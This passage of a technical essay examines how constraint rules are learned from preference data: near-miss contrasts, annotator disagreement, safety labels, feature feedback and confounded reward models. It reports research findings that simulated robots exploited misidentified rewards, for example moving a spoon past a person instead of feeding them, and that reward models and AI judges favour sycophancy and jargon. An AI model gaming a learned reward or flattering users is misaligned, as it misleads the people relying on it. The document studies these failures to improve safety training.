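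A better distance can also reduce the number of queries needed for rules that are hard to learn under Hamming distance. Some of these rules offer s alternative ways of being acceptable, each a short list of required features. Under Hamming distance, the number of queries grows with the total number of features, including irrelevant ones. Mansouri and colleagues instead measure the distance between two examples as the share of surviving rules that label them differently, which changes as learning proceeds. The learner asks about the empty response every time. Once it has found one alternative, every surviving rule labels that alternative acceptable and the empty response unacceptable, so the two are now as far apart as possible. The oracle therefore returns a different alternative next, and s queries find all of them. This method requires recalculating the distance after every round, which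 two programs can do but a human annotator hardly could.

Whatever distance is used, the number of queries needed to learn from closest contrasts is at least half the self-directed learning complexity of the class of rules. That complexity is the fewest mistakes a learner can be sure of finishing with if it goes through all possible examples in an order it chooses, predicts each label, and is told at once whether it was right. The proof shows that such a learner can get the answer to any contrast query by making at most two mistakes. It first predicts the label of x, which may be wrong. It then predicts x's true label for other examples in order of distance from x, and the first one it gets wrong is the closest contrast. For some classes of rules, the self-directed learning complexity is arbitrarily large even though the classes are simple by the standard measure of how much random data a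 learner needs.

### Imperfect contrasts

No annotator or model reliably produces the closest possible contrast. *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows the oracle some error. If the learner's example lies at distance r from the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, the contrast may lie up to f(r) away from the closest possible one, provided it still has the opposite label. The noise function f never decreases as r grows, so the error allowed for examples near the boundary is no larger than for distant ones.

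To learn a threshold, the learner queries the midpoint of the interval that could contain the cut-off. The contrast lies on the other side of the cut-off and overshoots it by no more than the noise allows, so the interval narrows from both sides. With f(r) = r²/4, an interval of length 1 shrinks to about 0.05 after one query and 0.00016 after two. Repeated halving would take 13 queries to reach the same length. If f(r) shrinks like r raised to a power greater than one, the number of queries grows with log log(1/ε) instead of log(1/ε).

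The gain depends on the error shrinking faster than the distance. If f(r) = r, for instance, each query cuts the interval to a quarter instead of a half. The learner then needs half as many queries, but each query supplies two labelled examples instead of one, so the total number of examples is about the same.

Half-spaces behave similarly if f(r) is at most r^(1+c) for some c above zero. The learner first queries the centre of the space, then queries each contrast it receives. Each step brings it closer to the boundary, where contrasts are more accurate. Finally, it draws a boundary at right angles to the line between the last two points. The number of queries grows with log log(1/ε) plus a term in log k for k dimensions, whereas with labels alone it grows as a power of 1/ε. If the boundary is known to pass through the centre, one query is enough, because the learner can start arbitrarily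 close to the boundary.

Alavi Razavi Ravari and colleagues also consider random noise, where f limits only the average error of a contrast. The average number of queries needed to reach a given accuracy stays about the same, but after any fixed number of queries the result is usually good and occasionally very bad. With half-spaces, the learner cannot verify which kind of result it has.

Learners that cannot choose their examples gain less. When the examples arrive at random, and assuming that the boundary passes through the centre and f(r) = r², their bound grows with 1/ε. Unlike the usual bounds for random examples, it does not grow with the number of dimensions.

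These results all concern thresholds and half-spaces. They assume that examples are spread evenly over a bounded space and that the true rule belongs to the class the learner is considering. They do not cover conjunctions or decision lists, so they do not show how much noise a learner of required and forbidden features could tolerate.

### How preference data depart from the model

Preference data usually violate the assumptions about selection. The developer has already picked the responses, so the learner does not choose the queries, and no one looks for the closest response with the opposite label. *XAudit* adds that the closest one in an existing dataset may be too far away to serve as a good contrast. There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two pieces of text, and labeling one response as better doesn't establish that the other is unacceptable. Mansouri and colleagues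 acknowledge that the assumption of perfect knowledge of the contrast set is "often too strong in practice".

A learner that makes this assumption when it is false can end up with an absurd rule. The acceptable painkiller response and the long, bulleted, apologetic reply that omitted the daily maximum differ in four features. If the learner takes the second to be the closest unacceptable response to the first, it has to treat everything closer as acceptable, including the original response with only the maximum removed, which is in fact unacceptable. No conjunction fits, since breaking any one condition would produce an unacceptable response that differs from the original in only one feature. If the learner also considers "or" rules, it will conclude that a response is acceptable if it states the maximum, is short, has no bullets, or does not apologise, and so it would accept a short reply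 with no maximum.

Mansouri and colleagues suggest that a program could apply the third test to existing data by giving x's label to every example that is closer to x than x′ is. On ordinary preference pairs, this would add many false labels like the one above.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied the same mistake in robots that learn from human behaviour. In their example, a robot watches a person cross a park and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If both grass and pavement are allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either, while a person who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that began with even odds should put the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds if it assumes the person isn't teaching, and at one if it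 assumes they are.

Milli and Dragan compare a robot that assumes people are teaching it with a simpler one that assumes they aren't. They prove that wrongly assuming people are teaching never gives a better result than wrongly assuming they aren't, provided that people who try to teach do at least as well with the simpler robot as people who don't. They also tested both robots on the behaviour of 60 people who moved through a grid in which some colours of tile carried a penalty. The robot that assumed teaching did worse than the simpler one with people who were not teaching, and slightly worse with people who were, though the second difference was not statistically significant. One explanation they support is that people vary in how much they adapt their behaviour to a learner. The experiment involved demonstrations in a small grid world, so it is only indirect evidence about preference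 labels.

For most preference data, it is therefore safer to drop the third test and rely on the labels alone, but this gives up much of the advantage of a close pair. A near miss can still show that one condition matters, as it did for Winston's program, but learning a conjunction of ten conditions then requires at least ten unacceptable examples, each breaking exactly one condition.

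## What a preference label says about a rule

In the last two sections, every learner had examples labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Preference data record only which of two responses an annotator preferred. The annotator may choose a response that breaks the rule or reject one that follows it.

### Four kinds of preference pair

The table below shows what a near-miss learner concludes in each of the four possible combinations if it takes "chosen" to mean acceptable and "rejected" to mean unacceptable. The table uses the painkiller rule "daily maximum (M) required, adult dose (D) forbidden".

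| Chosen | Rejected | How the two differ | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| acceptable | unacceptable | the rejected response omits M | M is required (true) |
| acceptable | acceptable | the rejected response does not ask the child's weight | asking the weight is required (false) |
| unacceptable | unacceptable | both omit M, and the rejected response also gives D | D is forbidden (true) and M is optional (false) |
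| unacceptable | acceptable | the chosen response adds D | D is required (the reverse of the truth) |

A preference between two acceptable responses can make the learner discard the true rule, and this is easy to miss because the annotator has done nothing wrong. Suppose the learner starts from the acceptable response in the earlier table, which leaves 64 possible rules. An annotator prefers it to an otherwise identical response that does not ask the child's weight. Both are safe, and the annotator just likes the question. The learner keeps only the 32 rules that require the question, which excludes the true rule. Genuine near misses for M and D then cut the 32 to 8, all of which still require the question. If an annotator later prefers a response without the question, no rule is left, and the learner cannot tell which label caused the error.

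A learner can avoid this by drawing a weaker conclusion from each pair. If annotators never prefer a violation to an acceptable response, a pair excludes only the rules that would accept the rejected response and reject the chosen one. Six features allow 729 rules. For a pair that differs only in M, labeling the chosen response "acceptable" and the rejected one "unacceptable" would leave 32 of them. The preference alone leaves 697, because it excludes only 32 rules, all of which forbid M. No number of preferences can exclude the rule that accepts everything, since that rule never rejects a chosen response.

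Pairs in which neither response is acceptable are common in at least one influential dataset. Developers have trained more than 200 models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, released in 2022. For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and then marked the more harmful of two responses, without a definition of harm. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the responses judged less harmful. Only 11.8 per cent refused on safety grounds or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question, and 43.7 per cent were harmful.

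A learner that treats these chosen responses as acceptable would therefore take many harmful replies as examples of good behaviour. It might also learn that gibberish is an acceptable answer. The audit is limited because the auditors did the labelling themselves and examined only the chosen responses, so it does not show how often a rejected response was acceptable. The 2022 models were also weak, and pairs from current models presumably contain fewer outright failures.

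Developers can prevent the problem by making sure, when they build the pairs, that "rejected" means unacceptable. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) had seven experts in Islamic ethics and related fields mark model responses as great, acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers used a response as the rejected half of a pair only if an expert had marked it unacceptable, and they left out 303 prompts that had no such response. This gave them 5,386 pairs. But experts wrote the chosen response in 91 per cent of the pairs, while models wrote the rejected ones, so authorship is confounded with acceptability.

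### How a prohibition becomes a price

As the first section showed, other merits can outweigh a violation in a reward model's score, and this can happen even if every annotator regards D as forbidden. Suppose that giving the adult dose lowers a response's score by 3 points and adding an explanation raises it by 4. The violating response then scores 1 point higher than a plain response that obeys the rule, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will prefer it 73 per cent of the time. If developers then train an assistant to score higher, the training pushes it towards the violating response.

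The figure of 3 comes from how consistently annotators reject the violation. If two responses differ only in D and annotators reject the one with D 95 per cent of the time, the best-fitting penalty is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. At 99.9 per cent it is about 6.9, which an added benefit worth 7 points would outweigh. If annotators reject D every time, a larger penalty always fits slightly better, so no finite value is best. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small regularization term against large scores in its theory, which makes the penalty finite again. Stopping training after a limited number of steps also keeps the penalty finite.

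Preferences also do not identify the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses. If annotators rank three responses in a clear order, the boundary could lie above all three, below all three, or in either gap. Every comparison would come out the same, so collecting more comparisons does not help. Adding a constant to all the scores does not change any prediction (see the first section), and the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. A score of 2 might therefore belong to a safe answer about painkillers and a dangerous one about explosives.

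### Annotators who hold different rules

So far the annotators have agreed on the rule. When they do not, a standard reward model combines their judgements without any record of who made which. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the label but does not reach the reward model. They prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating the other responses:

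$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of responses and p(a, b) is the share of annotators who prefer a to b. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators find the adult dose useful and value it at 1 point, while 40 per cent consider it forbidden and value it at −20. Its average value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 20 = −7.4, so it does a lot of harm on average. A comparison between a plain response and one that adds the dose records only which response each annotator prefers, not how strongly. The response with the dose wins 60 to 40, so the reward model scores it about 0.4 points higher, and that score doesn't show that the minority considers the dose forbidden.

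The result can change if the developer adds a safe but long-winded third response. Everyone prefers the plain response to the long-winded one. The majority still ranks the response with the dose first, and the minority ranks it last.

| Response | Against "with dose" | Against "plain" | Against "long-winded" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dose | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
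| Long-winded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The plain response now comes first, although the response with the dose still beats each of the others head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count. The failure happens to protect the minority in this case, but if the majority were 70 per cent, the response with the dose would win again, by 70 to 65. So whether a prohibition survives depends partly on which other responses the developer generated.

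Annotators can also exploit this. If the 60 per cent falsely claimed to prefer the long-winded response to the plain one, the plain response's average would fall to 40 per cent and the response with the dose would win. A different voting rule would have problems too because, as Lambert points out, Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule satisfies even a few basic fairness criteria.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot recover the average value of each response. Comparisons can recover it when disagreement adds the same random noise to every response, but a minority's prohibition affects only the responses that break it. Giving more weight to strong feelings isn't always an improvement, and the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

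They measured the effect on the Helpful and Harmless data, where the hidden context is whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harm. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested each on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response in 3.7 per cent of pairs, the one trained on helpfulness labels in 52.4 per cent, and the combined one in 25.1 per cent. But the harmlessness model judged helpfulness no better than chance, with an accuracy of 49.5 per cent.

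Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. In the better of two versions, ranking responses by the bottom of that range cut the combined model's rate to 13.4 per cent, still well above 3.7 per cent, and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, regards detection as the main use of the method, because developers can use wide score ranges to identify which data to look at more closely.

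### How much annotators disagree about safety

Recent measurements suggest that even specialists often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), experts rated AI responses to people seeking mental health support, and only about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses. Agreement was lowest on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where it was below chance. Interviews indicated that the experts disagreed about what an AI should do, and were not just applying a shared standard unevenly.

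Sencar and colleagues asked three senior scholars who had helped write the standard to compare responses from trained models. Their agreement on particular responses was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.142, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed much more about the models overall, and all three favoured the same ones.

Examples close to a rule's boundary may be especially hard to label. *BabelSafe* (2026) gave annotators a written safety rule and asked whether a text violated it. Their answers matched the dataset's machine-generated labels for 88.1 per cent of simple user queries, but only 72.6 per cent of responses that the developers had deliberately placed near the rule's boundary. Responses may be harder to judge than queries even when they are far from the boundary, so closeness may not explain the whole gap. Still, a near miss is close to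 the boundary by definition, so the pairs that could teach a learner most may also have the least reliable labels.

Agreement also depends on language and wording. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) found that Korean raters agreed almost perfectly on responses to English prompts, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a scale similar to kappa) above 0.9, but only moderately on responses to Korean prompts, at about 0.5. AI annotators also disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20 per cent of samples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and predicts that human annotators would differ more.

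Some low agreement scores exaggerate the disagreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) cautions that kappa and alpha can look poor when nearly all the labels are the same. For example, if two annotators each flag 5 of 100 responses, with no overlap, they agree on 90 responses, yet kappa is about −0.05. That low kappa is still informative for anyone learning a prohibition, because the annotators disagree about every response that either of them flagged.

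Benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) were split on whether low agreement among annotators is a defect to fix or a sign that people hold different views of safety. *PluriHarms* (2026) argues against averaging such differences away as noise. More labels will clarify a rule that annotators share but sometimes misapply. When annotators hold different rules, though, more labels only give a more precise estimate of a mixture that perhaps nobody endorses. The developer then has to decide whose rule to learn, and needs to know which annotator supplied each label.

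### Separate safety labels

The most direct fix is to ask annotators whether each response is safe, as well as which one is better. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), annotators, with help from AI, marked 265,000 question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe. For each unsafe answer, they recorded which of 19 kinds of harm it involved and how severe the harm was. They also compared pairs of answers to the same question, judging separately which was more helpful and which was more harmful.

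These labels let a learner sort every pair into one of the four cases in the table above. It can keep the pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer as possible near misses, and use the rest only to learn preferences. The labels also supply the missing boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Ji and colleagues trained a cost model in which a score above zero means harmful, and found that zero roughly matched the point where human graders began calling answers unsafe.

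They also compared assistants trained on the separate judgements with assistants trained on a single overall preference. For one of their three models, the version trained on separate judgements beat the original on harmlessness in 94.0 per cent of comparisons, compared with 88.6 per cent for the version trained on overall preferences. For another, the figures were almost equal, at 86.5 and 86.1 per cent. The two versions also used different training algorithms, so the differences may not be due entirely to the labels.

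This information costs more to collect. The project employed 28 full-time annotators, who still labelled some pairs inconsistently, and some of the harm categories overlapped. A safety label also depends on how "safe" is defined. When *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a stricter policy to the same dataset, some labels flipped, mostly for answers that gave harm-related facts in a neutral tone. It attributes the flips to systematic differences between the two policies. A response can also be safe but break another rule, which is why *Pluralis v0.1* includes a separate question about cultural appropriateness.

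Most importantly for a learner of constraints, "unsafe" does not identify the feature that made a response unsafe, so any confounds remain.

### Asking which feature decided the label

Annotators can supply that feature themselves. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, by Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, describes a learner that must justify each guess with an example it has already seen. It might guess that a seahorse is a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that a seahorse is a fish and, unlike a horse, lives in water. This feature only has to separate a group that includes seahorses from a group that includes horses, not all fish from all mammals.

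Applied to the painkiller rule, the method works like this:

1. The learner sees one acceptable response and uses it as its default, so it guesses that new responses are acceptable too.
2. It sees the long, bulleted, apologetic reply that omits the daily maximum, and guesses "acceptable". The annotator answers "unacceptable, because it has no daily maximum". The learner records that responses without M are unacceptable.
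3. It sees a response that states the maximum but adds the adult dose, and guesses wrongly again. The annotator names the adult dose, and the learner records that responses with D are unacceptable.

After two mistakes the learner has the correct rule, and the confounds in the long reply never misled it.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that their algorithm makes at most m² mistakes if the examples fall into m groups, each with one label, and any two groups with different labels can be separated by a single feature. The number of available features does not affect the limit. The rule with an exception for clinicians divides into 13 such groups, so the limit is 169 mistakes, whereas learning it from closest contrasts could take 1,023 queries. The two figures are not quite comparable, because correct guesses do not count toward the limit on mistakes. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General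 Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives a more extreme case, in which one of infinitely many features decides the label. A learner given only labels can keep making mistakes forever, while one that is also given the feature makes one mistake.

In return, the annotator has to do more work. In the published NIPS reviews of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), one reviewer worried that the method shifts the entire effort of building the model onto the user. The paper's experiment does not show how well people would manage this, because a program played the teacher. The experiment used 101 animals described by 21 features, and the program randomly picked a feature that distinguished one animal from another. Someone also has to be able to check new responses for the named feature, which is easy for "has bullet points" and much harder for "sounds condescending".

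Annotators may also name the wrong feature. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) shows that learning is still possible with an imperfect teacher, and that the number of features still does not affect the limit on mistakes. But Bar Oz and colleagues find that if a problem takes at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher, k faulty answers can raise the limit to (k + 1)d + k. With d = 10 and k = 5, the limit is 65 mistakes, and they construct problems for which no algorithm can guarantee fewer than 53. With labels alone, faulty answers add to the number of mistakes rather than multiplying it. For the grouped rules of Dasgupta and colleagues, the increase is smaller than in Bar Oz and colleagues' worst case, and each faulty answer adds a number of mistakes roughly proportional to m.

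A named feature also can't replace a safety label. In this method, the teacher names a feature only when two examples have different labels. But an annotator comparing two safe painkiller responses could truthfully explain, "I chose this one because it asks the child's weight." A learner that treated that explanation as a constraint would learn the same false rule as before.

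## When two responses differ in many features

Even if every label is correct, meaning that each chosen response is acceptable and each rejected one is unacceptable, the learner still has to work out which differences between the two responses caused the label.

### How much one pair rules out

After one acceptable painkiller response, 64 rules remain, and a near miss that differs in one feature halves them. Now suppose that the rejected response differs in k features. A remaining rule wrongly accepts that response only if it has no condition on any of the k. Each feature is a condition in half of the 64 rules, so the share with no condition on any of them is

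$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2^{-k}$$

The learner can exclude only that share.

| Features that differ | Rules excluded | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 16 | 48 |
| 3 | 8 | 56 |
| 4 | 4 | 60 |
| 6 | 1 | 63 |

The long, bulleted, apologetic reply that omits the daily maximum (M) differs in four features, so it leaves 60 rules.

The same reply is much more useful once the learner has seen more acceptable responses. The earlier version-space table has two acceptable responses, one of them long, bulleted and apologetic, and they leave only four rules: no conditions, "M required", "adult dose (D) forbidden", and both conditions. The long reply then excludes two of the four, the same two that a clean near miss would have excluded. Its length, bullets and apology no longer matter, because an acceptable response has already had all three.

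If the differences are independent, then, a learner doesn't need near misses. Suppose that each of the four irrelevant features is present or absent at random in every response, and that each rejected response breaks one of the two conditions, picked by a coin toss. The learner has the exact rule once two things have happened. Each irrelevant feature must have been both present and absent among the chosen responses, and the rejected responses must have included both kinds of violation. The chance of this after n pairs is

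$$\left(1 - 2^{\,1-n}\right)^5$$

which is about 96 per cent for eight pairs. With 1,000 irrelevant features instead of four, the exponent becomes 1,001, and 16 pairs are enough for a 97 per cent chance. The number of features hardly matters as long as they vary independently and the learner has the right ones on its list.

### Differences that occur together

Suppose that every response in the data that states the daily maximum is short, and every response that omits it is long. The true rule, "M required, D forbidden", then classifies every example the same way as "long answers forbidden, D forbidden". So does a rule with all three conditions. Adding more pairs like these doesn't help distinguish the three rules, because their results differ only for long responses that state the maximum and short ones that omit it, and the data contain neither.

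*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a well-known case from the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and a program can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. Those programs learned from the game's reward rather than from preferences, but the ambiguity is the same.

An imperfect correlation can also mislead a learner. If one pair in a hundred contains an exception, a learner needs about 300 pairs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. A version-space learner could exclude the wrong rules as soon as it saw a long, acceptable response that stated the maximum. A reward model adjusts its weights gradually to fit all the pairs. If it relied on length, it would already predict nearly all the labels, so rare exceptions might change it very little. If annotators also mislabel 5 per cent of pairs, their mistakes outnumber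 the real exceptions.

### Causal confusion in simulated robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) is the first systematic study of this problem in reward learning. The problem is called causal confusion, and it occurs when a model relies on features that merely correlate with the true cause in its training data. Tien, He and colleagues used three simulated robot tasks for which they knew the true reward. They generated attempts of varying quality, used the true reward to label which attempt was better in each of 52,326 pairs, trained a reward model on those pairs, and trained a robot to score highly on that model.

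| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Robot's success, learned reward | Robot's success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour a low signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's instead of a short distance. The two measures agree in front of the face, but behind the head the signed difference is negative, so the robot scored higher for moving the spoon past the person than for feeding them. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun because high speed and high reward were slightly correlated in the training data.

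The unseen pairs came from the same source as the training pairs and had the same correlations, so the accuracy figures didn't reveal the problem. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad behaviour above the best behaviour, so poor training of the robot doesn't explain the failures.

Removing the irrelevant features from the reward model's input greatly improved the robot's performance on the reaching task. It did not help on the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the model needed. Label noise made the robots perform worse even though the reward models' accuracy stayed high. In one comparison, reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs produced worse robots than models with 98.5 per cent accuracy trained on less data.

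Learning failed on the scratching task even with perfect labels, more data and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a ready-made feature recording whether the robot had scratched. The model could have computed this feature from the measurements it already had, but it did not learn to do so. Winston avoided a similar difficulty by giving his program the relations "supports" and "touches" at the start.

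The experiments used small networks with synthetic labels, and the correlations in the data were imperfect. The results therefore show only that 52,326 pairs were not enough, and more pairs might have helped.

### Style in language reward models

Reward models for text make similar mistakes about style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features: length, list formatting, technical jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

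These features often occur together in ordinary responses, since a long answer often has lists and jargon too. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite a response to increase one feature, for instance by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. They then had it rewrite the result to undo the change, and compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, people judged 100 such pairs, with three judgements per pair and the majority deciding.

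They compared these votes with the choices of four open reward models trained on the public Skywork collection and three commercial language models acting as judges. The skew rate is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. A good model should have the same skew rate as people, which need not be zero or 50 per cent.

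The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs, and on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. They preferred the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, but a skew this high was not necessarily a mistake, since people mostly preferred the list too and the reward models' miscalibration was lowest for this feature. For sycophancy, the reward models' preferences were close to people's. People chose the flattering version about 50 per cent of the time, while the commercial judges chose it about 75–85 per cent of the time.

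Some of this can be traced to the training data. In 2,500 Skywork pairs, annotators chose a response with a list over one without 65.5 per cent of the time, and a response with jargon over one without 54.4 per cent of the time. But the link between jargon and human choices was weaker in the edited pairs than in the training data. A plausible explanation is that jargon often accompanies something else people value, such as expertise, and loses its appeal when it appears alone. The difference could also arise because the edited pairs came from different annotators and questions.

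Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in their data. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with reward model preference. However, skew rates can exaggerate the effect because they record which version scores higher, not by how much. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 54.4 per cent preference for jargon corresponds to a lead of only 0.18 points, but a reward model that had learned exactly this lead would score the jargon version higher in every pair where nothing else differed. That small lead could still do harm, since training an assistant to raise its score would push it towards jargon wherever jargon didn't lower the score in some other way.

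### Repair by added counterexamples

The same researchers tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, keeping the original chosen response as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers.

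Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. The average hides large differences between the features:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
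| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The two increases are overcorrections. Before the repair, the reward models already chose sycophantic versions less often than people did and lists about as often, and the new pairs lowered both rates.

The original responses already differed in some ways and the rewrite adds another, so these pairs are not near misses. A version-space learner would gain nothing from them, because any rule that rejects the original response for one of those differences also rejects the rewritten one. A reward model can learn from them because they change how often responses with a given feature lose. But it learns that the feature is bad, even if the feature is irrelevant. To learn that lists don't matter, for example, it would also need pairs in which the response with the list wins.

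### Finding features that nobody listed

Bharadwaj and colleagues picked their five features in advance, but a developer looking for an unknown constraint may not know what to pick. Sparse autoencoders can suggest candidates. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, and a sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses such a list, x, as a combination of a few features out of a large set:

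$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from the features. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, so most features are inactive for any given text. The active features often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as code syntax or flattery.

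Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, use these features to find what separates chosen from rejected responses:

1. They run a language model on each response and record which features are active at its last token, the final piece of text the model reads.
2. They subtract how often each feature is active on rejected responses from how often it is active on chosen ones. A feature active on 30 per cent of chosen and 10 per cent of rejected responses would score 0.2.
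3. They keep the 128 features with the largest difference in each direction.
4. They train a small network to score responses using the directions in the activations that correspond to those 256 features.

With 1,000 labelled training examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, this model was more accurate than most of the full reward models trained for comparison. The second step selects features by frequency alone, so it can select a confound that is common in chosen responses as easily as a feature that caused the preference.

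In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build the features into the reward model itself. The score is a weighted sum, r = Σ wᵢzᵢ, so a developer can see how much each active feature contributed. GPT-4o labelled one feature associated with preferred responses "ethical considerations", covering privacy, respect and responsible communication. Developers can change a feature's weight directly. The researchers report that doing this for safety features changed scores on the targeted data but had very little effect on other scores. As in other reward models, a response's other merits can still outweigh a violation.

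### What separates chosen from rejected responses

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, analyse the dataset instead of a model trained on it. An off-the-shelf embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they subtract one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder trained on these *differences* learns 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature well enough. Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the annotators' choices:

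$$\Pr(a \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here z_j is how much more of feature j there is in response a than in the other response, and ℓ is the difference in length. A positive β means annotators tend to choose responses with more of the feature, after allowing for length.

The researchers distinguish between what a dataset can measure and what its annotators prefer. If both responses in every pair have a feature, or neither does, the labels contain no information about it. A developer can check for this before paying for any labels. For example, if no response in a painkiller dataset gives the adult dose, the list of features would not include it. But the list has only 32 features, so it could also leave out a difference that is rare in the data.

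Across seven datasets, several features were related to safety. The table shows how much a response's predicted chance of winning changes when it has each feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | goes along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| Helpful and Harmless | expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
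| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | avoids sexual or intimate roleplay and descriptions | −14 |

The two datasets show opposite preferences on refusals. In the LMArena pairs with strong values of the refusal feature, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content. Annotators overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. A learner that treated these labels as correct would learn a constraint against refusing. The preference against avoiding sexual content remained when the researchers left out every pair containing an explicit refusal, so it was not just a side effect of the preference against refusals.

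Movva and colleagues then swapped the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature. A reward model trained on the original data got 8.9 per cent of a benchmark's safety questions right, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Training on the swapped labels raised this to 46.2 per cent without significantly changing the other scores. This is useful evidence that a listed feature can locate harmful labels, although 46.2 per cent is still a poor result. The labels also don't show that the annotators were wrong, so the researchers had to make that judgement themselves.

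On LMArena, the features recovered 93 per cent of a full reward model's advantage over guessing, but on the Helpful and Harmless data they recovered only 30 per cent. This may be because the method compares responses without using the prompt, and many constraints depend on the prompt. For example, the adult dose is what an adult asking about themselves needs, but it is a hazard in an answer about a child.

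### Features that predict a label without causing it

Movva and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether their features influenced the annotators. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, the predicted chance of winning was 34 percentage points lower for responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. The annotators were probably rejecting digressions rather than environmentalism. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, and 75 per cent of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on this data could nevertheless learn to give lower scores to answers that emphasise sustainability, even when the question is about the environment.

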